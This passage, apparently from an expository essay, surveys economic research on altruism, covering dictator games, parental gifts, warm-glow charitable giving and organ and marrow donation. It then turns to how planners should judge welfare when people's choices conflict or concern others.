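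Social norms could have a similar effect without an audience. Giving nothing is the meanest thing dictators can do when they can only give, but it looks like restraint when they can also take. Norms also differ between people. In a 2007 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, pairs of players invested money, and luck determined whether an investment doubled or quadrupled. The players then divided the proceeds. An estimated 44 per cent of them thought equal shares were fair, 38 per cent thought shares should match the amounts invested, and 18 per cent thought each person should keep whatever their own investment had produced. A player in the last group might keep everything she had earned and still care a great deal about fairness.

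A utility function can include image or norms but, as with the polite guest, it can fit any behavior unless we restrict what counts as a different outcome. Sobel makes the same point about theories of this kind: "Rejecting a model is easy, rejecting an approach is nearly impossible." Andreoni and Bernheim's model could have been proved wrong because it predicted that dictators would give the same specific amount that chance might give, while a vague appeal to norms after seeing List's results is much harder to prove wrong.

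Dictators may also give because of the experiment itself. Someone who has just received money from a researcher, along with instructions about dividing it, may conclude that the researcher expects her to share. A taking option suggests a different expectation. Andreoni and Miller cite two studies in which not even the experimenters could tell who had given what, and average gifts were only 9 and 15 per cent. But these procedures may have led some dictators to doubt that the other person existed. Later studies found that hiding choices from the experimenter made little difference. Fehr and Charness also report generous behaviour in various games with stakes of up to 10,000 dollars, so small stakes alone don't explain dictators' gifts.

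### From one setting to another

Andreoni and Miller acknowledged that their test covered only one situation. They wrote the dictator's utility as a function of her money, the other person's money and features of the situation, such as how anonymous it is and how the experimenter describes the choice. Their experiment varied only the budgets. It shows that most of the students had something close to a consistent ranking in that situation, but not that the ranking would stay the same if the students could take money or avoid information.

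Some preferences do seem to carry over from one experiment to another. Andreoni and Miller used their estimates to predict behaviour in one of their earlier experiments, in which students played a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. They predicted that between 6 and 22 per cent would cooperate, and 20 per cent did. The range is wide because, according to the estimates, one large group would have been indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

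A stable preference can also lead to very different behaviour in different games. Suppose two people compete for an offer of 3 per cent of a sum, and the proposer keeps the rest if either accepts. A person who hates inequality would refuse this offer if she were alone. But if she expects her competitor to accept, refusing won't prevent the inequality, so she might as well accept too. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts this, and people in experiments reject unfair offers much less often when they have competitors. We therefore can't conclude that someone's preferences have changed just because she is generous in one game and seems selfish in another.

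However, the estimated parameters vary between games. In a later version of Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, which Fehr and Charness cite, the average dislike of being behind, *b*, was 0.27 in dictator experiments and 0.73 in games where both people make decisions. In an ultimatum game, someone with a *b* of 0.27 would accept 2 units out of 10, because 2 − 0.27 × 6 is positive, but someone with a *b* of 0.73 would refuse. These averages come from different studies and partly from different kinds of people, but they suggest that people mind being behind more when an opponent has put them there. A researcher who used the dictator average to predict a typical person's response to an offer of 2 units would probably be wrong.

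## Evidence from families, charities and organ donors

Many parents give money to their adult children, and surveys record both the gifts and what the parents and children earn. The sums are larger than in most laboratory games, and the people know each other, but no experimenter controls what the parents expect in return. To look for altruism in such data, economists need a prediction that holds no matter how much parents care about their children.

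Pure altruism, which is concern for how well another person fares, whoever brings it about, implies such a prediction. The parent in the rotten kid example had 80 and gave her child 30, so that each had 50. If a dollar moves from the child to her before she gives, she has to give 31 to reach the same split, so her gift rises by exactly the dollar that moved.

A parent who wanted to keep 70 of every 100 would likewise give 10 before the change and 11 after it. The prediction requires only that she already gives something.

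Economists don't observe income being moved from one family member to another, so they estimate separately how gifts respond to each person's income. A parent who splits her and her child's combined income equally gives 50 cents more when her own income rises by a dollar and 50 cents less when the child's does. A parent who keeps 70 per cent gives 30 cents more in the first case and 70 cents less in the second. Under pure altruism, the increase and the decrease always add up to a dollar.

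### A dollar moved within the family

Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, tested this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey that covers parents and their adult children. They found that moving a dollar from a child to parents who were already giving him money would raise their gift by less than 13 cents.

The theory behind the test is more realistic than the example. Altonji and colleagues allowed for uncertain incomes and for limits on borrowing, which give parents a reason to help at one time and not another. They also allowed some families to be more altruistic than others. The estimate still fell far short of a dollar.

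A purely altruistic parent might still fail the test. If a child loses his job and his mother concludes that he will earn less for years, she may save some money to help him later, so her gift this year rises by less than his loss. McGarry (2000), in *Testing Parental Altruism*, analysed gifts over time and concluded that many earlier tests had been too restrictive. She also found that different children often received money in different periods, and that gifts were strongly correlated with temporary changes in the recipient's income. A single year's gifts may therefore be a poor measure of a parent's concern.

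Adding up gifts over a lifetime reduces this problem. Altonji and Villanueva (2003), in *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, estimated that American parents spend about 2 cents of an extra dollar of lifetime resources on gifts to adult children and leave them another 2 or 3 cents in bequests. They had to infer the bequests from parents' wealth late in life and their chance of dying at each age.

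These few cents are weaker evidence against altruism than they seem. Parents spend about five times as much of the extra dollar on raising their children and sending them to college. The average also includes parents who give nothing, perhaps because their children are already well off, and pure altruism doesn't predict that such parents will respond to a small change in income. Still, Altonji and Villanueva consider their results broadly consistent with other evidence that gifts respond less to income than altruism predicts.

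Parents may also give their children money in return for things like visits or help around the house. In 1987 the economist Donald Cox found that recipients with higher incomes got larger transfers. We would expect the opposite from altruists, but the pattern makes sense if a busy, well-paid child charges more for his time. Later studies suggest, more tentatively, that children who earn more get smaller gifts.

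Even if a mother gives her son more money when he gets poorer, she may be paying for his visits rather than helping him out of concern. Suppose he effectively charges her 10 dollars a visit, and she "buys" four visits. If he loses income and would now come for 8 dollars, she might buy six, so her payments would rise from 40 dollars to 48. McGarry thinks our ability to tell altruism from exchange in this kind of data is "severely limited".

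### Grants, raises and gifts to charity

Pure altruism similarly predicts that if the government taxes a donor and gives the money to the cause she supports, she will cut her own gift by the same amount, provided she was giving at least that much. Suppose a foundation has given 4 dollars towards books for a child, and Ana, who has 46 dollars, wants the child to get books worth 24 dollars. She gives 20 and keeps 26. Then the government taxes her 6 dollars and adds the money to the foundation's gift. If she now gives 14, she still keeps 26 and the child still gets 24. Since she doesn't care who pays for the books, she cuts her gift by the full 6 dollars.

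Friedman's *More on Altruism* explains a stranger implication, which Howard Margolis found. A woman earns 100,000 dollars a year and gives 10,000 of it to the Red Cross because she cares about the people it serves. If she then gets a raise of 10,000 dollars, how much of the raise will she donate?

Before the raise, she donated until another dollar was worth the same to her whether she spent it or gave it away. If she spent the whole raise on herself, another dollar of spending would be worth less to her than a dollar donated, so she should donate more. But donating more hardly reduces the value of the next donated dollar. If the Red Cross divides its money among ten thousand people, an extra 1,000 dollars gives each of them ten cents, and they need the next dollar almost as much as before. So she gives another 1,000, and then another, until she has donated nearly all of the raise.

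To work out how much she keeps, we assume that everyone's private utility is the logarithm of their money and that each person the Red Cross helps has 20,000 dollars. She was spending 90,000 dollars on herself, four and a half times what each of them has, and she will want to keep that ratio. Donating the raise gives each of them about one dollar, so she keeps about 4.50 dollars and donates the other 9,995.50. If she had taken a pay cut of 10,000 dollars, her yearly gift would have fallen to about 4.50 dollars.

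Friedman cites no figures on how donors respond to raises, but few people seem likely to behave like this. Adding other charities to the example doesn't help, since any charity that spreads its money over many people has the same effect.

James Andreoni proposed a repair in 1989 and 1990. He suggested that people also get a "warm glow", satisfaction from the act of giving itself, apart from what the gift achieves. Utility then depends on the donor's own consumption, the total the charity receives and the donor's own gift. For example:

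U = (1 − *a* − *b*) × ln(consumption) + *a* × ln(total) + *b* × ln(gift)

Here *a* is the weight on what the charity can do, and *b* is the weight on warm glow. Ana's gift counts twice, as part of the total and as her own. If *b* is zero, she is a pure altruist. If *a* is zero, she gives only for the warm glow, and what other people give makes no difference to her.

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.1, a person always gives a tenth of her income. Margolis's donor would then give 1,000 dollars of her raise, which seems much more realistic. If the government taxed her a dollar to fund the charity, her gift would fall by only 10 cents.

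### Separating the two motives

Laboratory experiments have found anything from no displacement to complete displacement. In one by Gary Bolton and Elena Katok, some dictators started with 18 dollars and the other person with 2, while others started with 15 and the other person with 5. Pure altruists would give 3 dollars less in the second case. Gifts fell by about 2.20 dollars, or 74 per cent of that difference. Displacement was 72 per cent in Andreoni's experiment and 90 per cent in a later one. Matthias Sutter and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann repeated Andreoni's experiment and found complete displacement. Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston found either no displacement or complete displacement, depending on how they described the tax.

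Most of these studies rejected pure altruism. But Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, show that a single measurement can't reveal how much warm glow matters. Under Andreoni's theory, displacement depends on how much the charity already has. The formula above gives these figures for two donors who each have 40 dollars:

| Amount others give | Displacement if *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1 | Displacement if *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.8 |
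|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 27% | 80% |

An experimenter who measured displacement only when others gave 10 dollars would find 80 per cent for both donors, although one cares mostly about the charity's work and the other doesn't care about it at all. The warm-glow donor always gives 80 per cent of her income, so each dollar of tax reduces her gift by 80 cents. For the donor who cares mostly about the charity's work, displacement falls as the total given grows. Each further dollar then does less good, so her reason for giving one more is increasingly the warm glow, which other people's gifts can't replace.

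Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues therefore measured displacement at two levels. They paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a child whose home had just burned down. A foundation gave a fixed sum toward books for the child, and the student could add to it out of a budget of 40 or 46 dollars. The American Red Cross handed over the books, and the students knew nobody else would provide any. Each student made six decisions with different sums, and the experimenters carried out one of them.

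When the foundation's gift rose from 4 dollars to 10 and each student's money fell from 46 to 40, students' gifts fell by 97 cents for each dollar the foundation added, close to what pure altruism predicts. When the foundation's gift rose from 28 to 34, with the same cut in students' money, their gifts fell by only 82 cents per dollar. Displacement therefore shrank as the charity got more, as Andreoni's theory predicts. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because a drop this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if displacement stayed the same.

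In other decisions in the experiment, the foundation gave more but the student's own money stayed at 40 dollars. Students then cut their gifts by 64 cents for each extra dollar the foundation gave at the lower level and by 42 cents at the higher one, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance. Students who gave only for the warm glow wouldn't have changed their gifts.

Fitting the formula to all the students together gives an *a* of 0.59 and a *b* of 0.02, so warm glow makes up about 3 per cent of the total weight on giving. Individual estimates vary more: 37 students seem to have been pure altruists, 33 seem to have had both motives and eight seem to have given only for the warm glow. Six of the other seven always gave everything or nothing, and the seventh came close to always giving everything, so their weights can't be worked out from their choices. Each student made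 only six decisions, so some could easily be in the wrong group.

Even a small weight on warm glow can matter a great deal. According to the estimates, once others had given a child more than about 62 dollars, a student with 40 dollars would have had only warm glow as a reason to give another dollar. Large charities receive far more than that from other donors, so the same person might give to one child out of concern for the child and to a national appeal mostly for the satisfaction of giving. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also warn that people may have different motives for other kinds of giving, such as donating to their old university.

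The "warm glow" formula can't be used to distinguish between several motives for giving. It fits someone who enjoys giving and someone who feels guilty unless she donates a certain share of her income. It also fits the choices of Ana, who gives a tenth of her income because she thinks she ought to and expects no satisfaction from it, which Sen would call commitment.

### Kidneys and social distance

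Bergstrom, Garratt and Sheehan-Connor (2007), in *One Chance in a Million*, observe that few people would undergo surgery to give a kidney to a stranger, but many would do it for someone they love. Concern for others evidently falls with social distance, and psychologists have tried to measure how fast.

In 2006 Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin asked students to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, starting with the very closest. The students then made hypothetical choices between money for themselves and money for the person at position N on the list. The amount they would give up fell with distance roughly as follows:

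value to me = amount / (1 + *k* × N)

If *k* is 0.05, giving 100 dollars to the closest person is worth 95 dollars to the chooser, and giving it to the hundredth person is worth 17. If *k* is 0.01, the figures are 99 and 50. So two people who treat their families almost identically can treat acquaintances very differently.

In 2017 Kruti Vekaria, Abigail Marsh and colleagues gave a task of this kind to people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. The donors' generosity fell less steeply with distance than a comparison group's. This suggests that their concern for strangers extends beyond the decision to donate. But they had chosen to donate and then to take part in research about it, so they may not resemble other generous people. They also did the task after the operation, by which time they may have come to see themselves as people who help strangers.

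A kidney donation alone does not show whether the donor cares about the recipient. Someone who gives a kidney to her brother may love him, or she may dread telling the family that she refused. Even a kidney for a stranger can be part of an exchange. Suppose Ana wants to give Ben a kidney, but his body would reject it, and Cleo has the same problem with her brother. If Ana's kidney suits Cleo's brother and Cleo's suits Ben, the two women can swap recipients. Ana then gives a kidney to a man she has never met, although she may care only about Ben. Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver designed networks for such trades.

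### The bone-marrow registry

Bone-marrow donors usually can't expect anything in return. Some patients with leukaemia and other blood diseases need blood-forming cells from a person with a compatible immune system. The chance that two strangers of the same race match is less than one in ten thousand, so health authorities keep lists of volunteers whose immune type they have tested. By 2007 these lists had about eleven million names worldwide. Joining is painless, but donating can involve a needle in the pelvis under anaesthetic and soreness for days or weeks.

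A volunteer's help may also be unnecessary, because someone else on the list may have the same type. Bergstrom and colleagues ask when a person who cares only about results would join. Let B be the value to her of saving a patient nobody else on the list could save, C the burden on her of donating, and *h* the chance that, if the registry calls her, she is the only match. If she puts no value on sparing another volunteer from donating, she should join when *h* × B is greater than C.

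They used the distribution of immune types to estimate *h* for the main American registry at about 0.08 for white volunteers and 0.78 for African Americans, who have more varied immune types and fewer people on the registry. A white volunteer would therefore have to value saving the stranger 12.5 times as much as avoiding the donation, and an African American only about 1.3 times as much.

If people knew these odds and cared equally about strangers, far more African Americans should have joined. But 2.4 per cent of eligible African Americans had joined, compared with 2.7 per cent of eligible white Americans. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the registry doesn't tell volunteers their odds, and other factors, such as how it recruits people, could affect who joins.

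Bergstrom and colleagues then add social acclaim for joining and shame for refusing to donate. A little acclaim can be enough to make someone join, because the registry will probably never call. Suppose donating would lower a white volunteer's utility by 1 unit, and being the only match would raise it by 10. If the registry calls, she expects donating to leave her worse off by 1 − 0.08 × 10 = 0.2 units. But the chance of a call is about 1.3 per cent, so joining lowers her expected utility by only 0.0026 units. She will join for any acclaim worth more than that, while hoping that nobody ever needs her. If the call comes, she will donate only if the shame of refusing would lower her utility by more than 0.2 units.

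About 30 per cent of white registrants and 60 per cent of African American registrants don't donate when the registry asks. Some may have joined for the acclaim, but others are ill or have moved without leaving an address, so these figures don't show how common that motive is.

In a field experiment in Gothenburg, which Bergstrom and colleagues describe, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited people to give blood. They offered some people no payment, some about $7, and some a choice between keeping the money and giving it to charity. Only about half as many women were willing to give blood for the payment as for nothing, but the option of giving the money to charity removed the difference. The offers made no significant difference among men. Concern for patients alone can't explain the women's choices, because a patient gets the same blood whether or not the donor is paid.

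## Judging what is better for people with such preferences

Economists who advise governments usually assume that people are better off with what they would choose for themselves. This assumption is hard to apply to someone whose choices conflict. It can also mislead when someone chooses partly for other people's sake, because her choices then reflect their good as well as her own.

### Relying on choices that don't conflict

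Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that X is better for a person than Y if she never chooses Y when X is available. Suppose the coffee drinker with circular preferences chooses A when she can have any of the three cups.

| Cups on offer | Her choice |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
| A, B and C | A |

She never takes B when she could have A, so A is better for her than B. She never takes C when she could have B, so B is better than C. But she takes C over A from one menu and A over C from another, so the rule doesn't rank those two. A friend who has to pick one of the three cups for her should pick A. If only A and C are left, he can pick either.

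The rule can never produce a circle as long as she chooses something from every menu. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, she could choose none of the three when offered them all, because each cup would be ruled out by another. So nobody can use a money pump against a planner who follows the rule. Bernheim and Rangel also compare it with other rules that never count what she chose as worse than something else on the menu. They prove that their rule ranks every pair of options that any of these others ranks.

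The rule often doesn't rank one option above another. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, someone takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The rule doesn't rank strawberry jam against nothing, and Bernheim and Rangel think a case could be made for either. It also doesn't rank 10 today against 15 tomorrow for Ana, because she plans to wait for the 15 but then takes the 10.

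We could try to remove that conflict by treating "10, chosen on the day" and "10, chosen a week ahead" as different options. Bernheim and Rangel reply that a planner could then learn nothing from her choices, because "10, chosen by the planner" would be a third option.

Ana alternates between wanting company and dreading it, so the rule can't rank any two sizes of party. But it ranks a party with good wine above the same party without it, because she would choose the wine in either mood. If she has a complete ranking in each mood and could face any menu in either mood, the rule ranks two options only when she ranks them the same way in both moods.

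The more a person's choices conflict, the fewer options the rule can rank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst discard some choices, such as those the person made when someone was confusing or manipulating her, but they want explicit and preferably objective reasons for doing so. Someone who makes the same mistake every time never contradicts herself, so unless the analyst discards those choices, the rule counts the mistaken choice as better for her. Because Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by choice, whatever the reason for the choice, their rule also implies that keeping a burdensome promise is better for Ana if she always keeps it, which Sen would deny.

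### What someone would want without mistakes

A common alternative is to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification. It seems reasonable for simple errors. If Ana misreads an address and drives to the wrong restaurant, we know where she wanted to go.

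Infante and his co-authors object that the method assumes there is a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a "psychological shell". Suppose Ana takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. She may agree that position shouldn't matter, but it doesn't follow that she would prefer one to the other if she ignored it. She may form a preference only when she sees the counter.

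*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This avoids the psychological objection, but there may be several ways to make someone's attitudes fit together. Reversing any one of the coffee drinker's three preferences would remove the circle and leave her with the ranking A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B. Consistency alone doesn't favour any of these.

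Some economists would instead measure well-being directly, without relying on choices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) finds serious conceptual difficulties both in this approach and in trying to infer hidden objectives from inconsistent choices.

An adviser could also point out the conflict and let the person resolve it. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which of Allais's choices were rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. It is hard to know whether the argument helped them see what they already wanted or gave them a new preference.

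### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching people for longer wouldn't settle the matter. They were studying machines that learn what people want by observing them, but a human observer has the same problem. They explain a person's behaviour by her goals together with a "planner", which is whatever turns her goals into actions, including her biases, and an observer sees only the actions.

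Suppose Ana invites twenty people to dinner. At least three explanations fit.

| Ana's goal | Her planner |
|---|---|
| Company | Does whatever best serves her goal |
| Solitude | Does whatever worst serves her goal |
| None | Invites twenty people whatever her goal is |

Any goal fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Asking Ana what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are behaviour too, and someone who always frustrates her own goals might also misreport them.

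Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the goal and one for the planner, so the two programs are about equally long. The third explanation is little more than a list of what Ana does. Any explanation can be used to generate that list, so none can be much simpler than the list, and the third explanation is close to the simplest possible.

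A sensible explanation has to include her actual biases and how strong each one is. For example, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that details like these make sensible explanations more complex than the strange ones. They can't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language where the sensible explanation is the shortest. The comparison between a goal and its opposite is more secure, since it requires only a language where a minus sign is easy to write.

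An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely or which behaviour is roughly rational. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Bernheim and Rangel's rule also depends on the normative assumption that a choice is good guidance when it doesn't conflict with other choices. If we thought Ana always frustrated her own goals, we would reverse all of the rule's verdicts. That belief would be absurd, but her choices alone couldn't disprove it.

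### Counting concern for others twice

Suppose now that Ana's preferences are consistent and a planner knows them. The planner still has to decide whether to count the part that concerns Ben.

This matters most if the planner adds up people's utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains John Harsanyi's main argument for adding. Suppose that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms hold for what is better for each person and for what is better overall. Suppose also that a prospect is better overall whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then what is better overall must correspond to a weighted sum of individual utilities. The paper states the theorem in terms of what is better *for* each person, but one can also state it in terms of what each person prefers. The two versions can lead to different recommendations when people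 are altruistic.

If the planner adds up total utilities, the solution of the coupled equations U = u + *a*V and V = v + *b*U gives:

U + V = [(1 + *b*)u + (1 + *a*)v] / (1 − *ab*)

Each person's private utility counts once for its own sake, and again to the extent that the other person cares about them. If Ana puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's total utility and Ben doesn't care about her, his private utility counts 1.5 times and hers counts once.

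Suppose the planner can give Ana something worth 7 units to her, or give Ben something worth 5 units to him.

| | Ana gets 7 | Ben gets 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's total utility | 7 | 2.5 |
| Ben's total utility | 0 | 5 |
| Sum | 7 | 7.5 |

The planner gives the 5 units to Ben. If Ana had been selfish, the sums would have been 7 and 5, and she would have got the 7 units. She loses out because she cares about Ben, though not enough to want him to have the 5 units instead of her having the 7. If she knew how the planner decided, she would have a reason to hide her concern for him. The problem disappears if they care about each other equally (*a* = *b*).

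Hatred has worse effects. If three neighbours each put a weight of −0.5 on Ben's utility, and he doesn't care about them, his private utility has a total weight of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The planner would then make him worse off even if others gained only satisfaction at his loss.

Harsanyi thought planners should ignore antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude preferences about other people's lives, even kind ones. In one of his examples, citizens who don't swim support a new swimming pool because they admire athletes, so the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, also cites the economists Paul Milgrom and Itai Sher in favour of leaving them out of welfare analysis, especially when the preferences express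 a moral concern.

If the planner counts only private utilities, Ana gets her 7 units. But this policy can overrule everyone at once. Suppose Ana, Cleo and Dan each put a weight of 0.5 on Ben's utility, he doesn't care about them, and each of the three can give up 1 unit so that Ben gains 2.5 in all. Each of them loses 1 and gains 1.25 from his good fortune, so all four want to go ahead. The sum of their private utilities would fall by 0.5, so the planner would stop them. Eden makes the general point that planners violate the Pareto principle if they treat people's preferences about their own consumption differently from their preferences about other people's. (In the coupled equations, this takes at least three people if all the weights are between 0 and 1. With two, any change that both want also raises the sum of their private utilities.)

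Eden describes another objection, from the economist Debraj Ray. Parents' love for their children doesn't seem to be a moral opinion about them. Parents feel real pleasure when their children are happy and real pain when they suffer, so these feelings are part of the parents' own good.

Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If a mother is miserable because her child is ill, that is sympathy, and a planner who counts both people's suffering isn't double counting. If someone merely thinks that sick children ought to get treatment, that is commitment, and treating a child doesn't produce a second benefit for her. So if Ana really gets 2.5 units of happiness from Ben's gain, the planner hasn't miscounted. She can still complain that the result is unfair, and so can an orphan who, because nobody loves him, gets less than a child with the same needs.

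Between generations, the effect mostly cancels out. Suppose a grandmother puts a weight of 0.5 on her son's private utility, and he puts the same weight on his daughter's. In the sum of the three total utilities, the grandmother's private utility counts once, while her son's and granddaughter's count 1.5 times each. The son's love for his daughter doesn't give her an advantage over him, because his mother loves him just as much.

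Eden extends this to an endless line of generations. If population growth is constant and the planner gives future generations enough weight, love within families has no effect on how the planner should trade one generation's consumption against another's. With realistic changes in population growth, it has very little effect. But the planner has to keep counting the preferences of people who have died. The model also treats everyone in a generation alike, so it doesn't resolve the orphan's case.

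### When nobody objects

A planner who approves only changes that nobody opposes doesn't need to add up utilities, but still has to decide which objections count. John Stuart Mill thought that a group should be free to do what its members all want as long as they don't damage the interests of anyone outside it. Outsiders' disapproval alone is no reason to stop them. Mill's principle therefore seems to permit more than a rule that lets anyone veto a change.

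Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, shows that the two principles permit exactly the same changes under certain conditions. Suppose there are only two people, Ana and Ben, and Ana wants a change that doesn't lower Ben's private utility, v. Ben's total utility is V = v + *b*U, where U is Ana's total utility and *b* isn't negative. Since U rises and v doesn't fall, V can't fall, so Ben has no objection.

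For larger groups, Green assumes that people's interests can vary independently and that some change would benefit everyone. He also needs conditions on their preferences, which are roughly these:

- People care only about interests, their own and other people's. If a change affects only Ana's interests, she wants it exactly when it serves them.
- Nobody is paternalistic. If a change doesn't harm Ana's interests and nobody else minds it, she doesn't mind it either.
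- The way Ana trades off the interests of some people doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is.
- People agree about the relative size of gains to any one person, such as whether Ben would gain more by moving from a hovel to a cottage or from a mansion to a palace.

The conditions rule out some of the cases Mill had in mind. Suppose a prude objects to Ana reading *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, although her reading it affects nobody's interests. Mill's principle lets her read it, but the prude could veto it under a rule of unanimity. Envy can violate the third condition, as when someone wants people poorer than himself to gain and richer people to lose. Green finds the fourth condition doubtful in education and medicine, because people disagree about how much arithmetic matters compared with the arts, or how to divide research money between rare diseases of the young and common diseases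 of the old. The third and fourth conditions aren't always necessary. In one of Green's examples, people care about whoever is worst off, which violates both conditions, but the two principles still agree.

Green applies his result to the choice between giving poor people cash and giving them things like housing. Some people favour cash because it is more efficient, and others because it respects recipients' right to decide for themselves. If the result's conditions hold, an efficient programme never goes against recipients' preferences about how to use what they get, so a planner who makes the programme efficient also satisfies this part of the argument about autonomy. But requiring unanimity doesn't settle whether to give 7 units to Ana or 5 to Ben, because each of them would object to one of the options.

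### Helping someone who would rather help others

Friends face a similar decision. Suppose Cleo wants to spend 100 dollars on something for Ana. A day at a spa would do Ana good, but she would rather Cleo gave the money to a children's hospital. Cleo can serve Ana's welfare by paying for the spa or satisfy Ana's preference by making the donation. If Ana never hears about the donation, it won't improve her life in any ordinary sense.

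If Cleo pays for the spa, she gives Ana something Ana would have asked her not to buy. Ana hasn't made a mistake, unlike a friend who is driving to the wrong restaurant, so Cleo is replacing Ana's view of what matters with her own. When several altruists are involved, serving their welfare can even lead to a result none of them wants, as it did when the planner stopped the gift to Ben.

But serving preferences could require Cleo to spend her money on things that seem to do no good. She might have to move a stone in a distant field because someone wants the number of stones there to be even, although he will never know whether it is. If enough people far away badly wanted Ben to suffer, she might have to hurt him, even if none of them would ever find out. She could ignore cruel preferences, as Harsanyi recommended, but she would then again be relying on her own view of what matters. And if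 she and Ana each want only what the other wants, neither has a basis for choosing, as in the coupled equations.

Cleo could compromise by choosing something that is good for Ana and that Ana would be glad to have. Ana might enjoy the spa and prefer it to nothing, even though she would have preferred the donation. Cleo then doesn't have to support every cause Ana cares about, and she doesn't force anything on Ana. Cleo could also give Ana the 100 dollars and let her decide, but if Cleo knows that Ana will donate all of it, she still has to choose between Ana's welfare and Ana's preferences.
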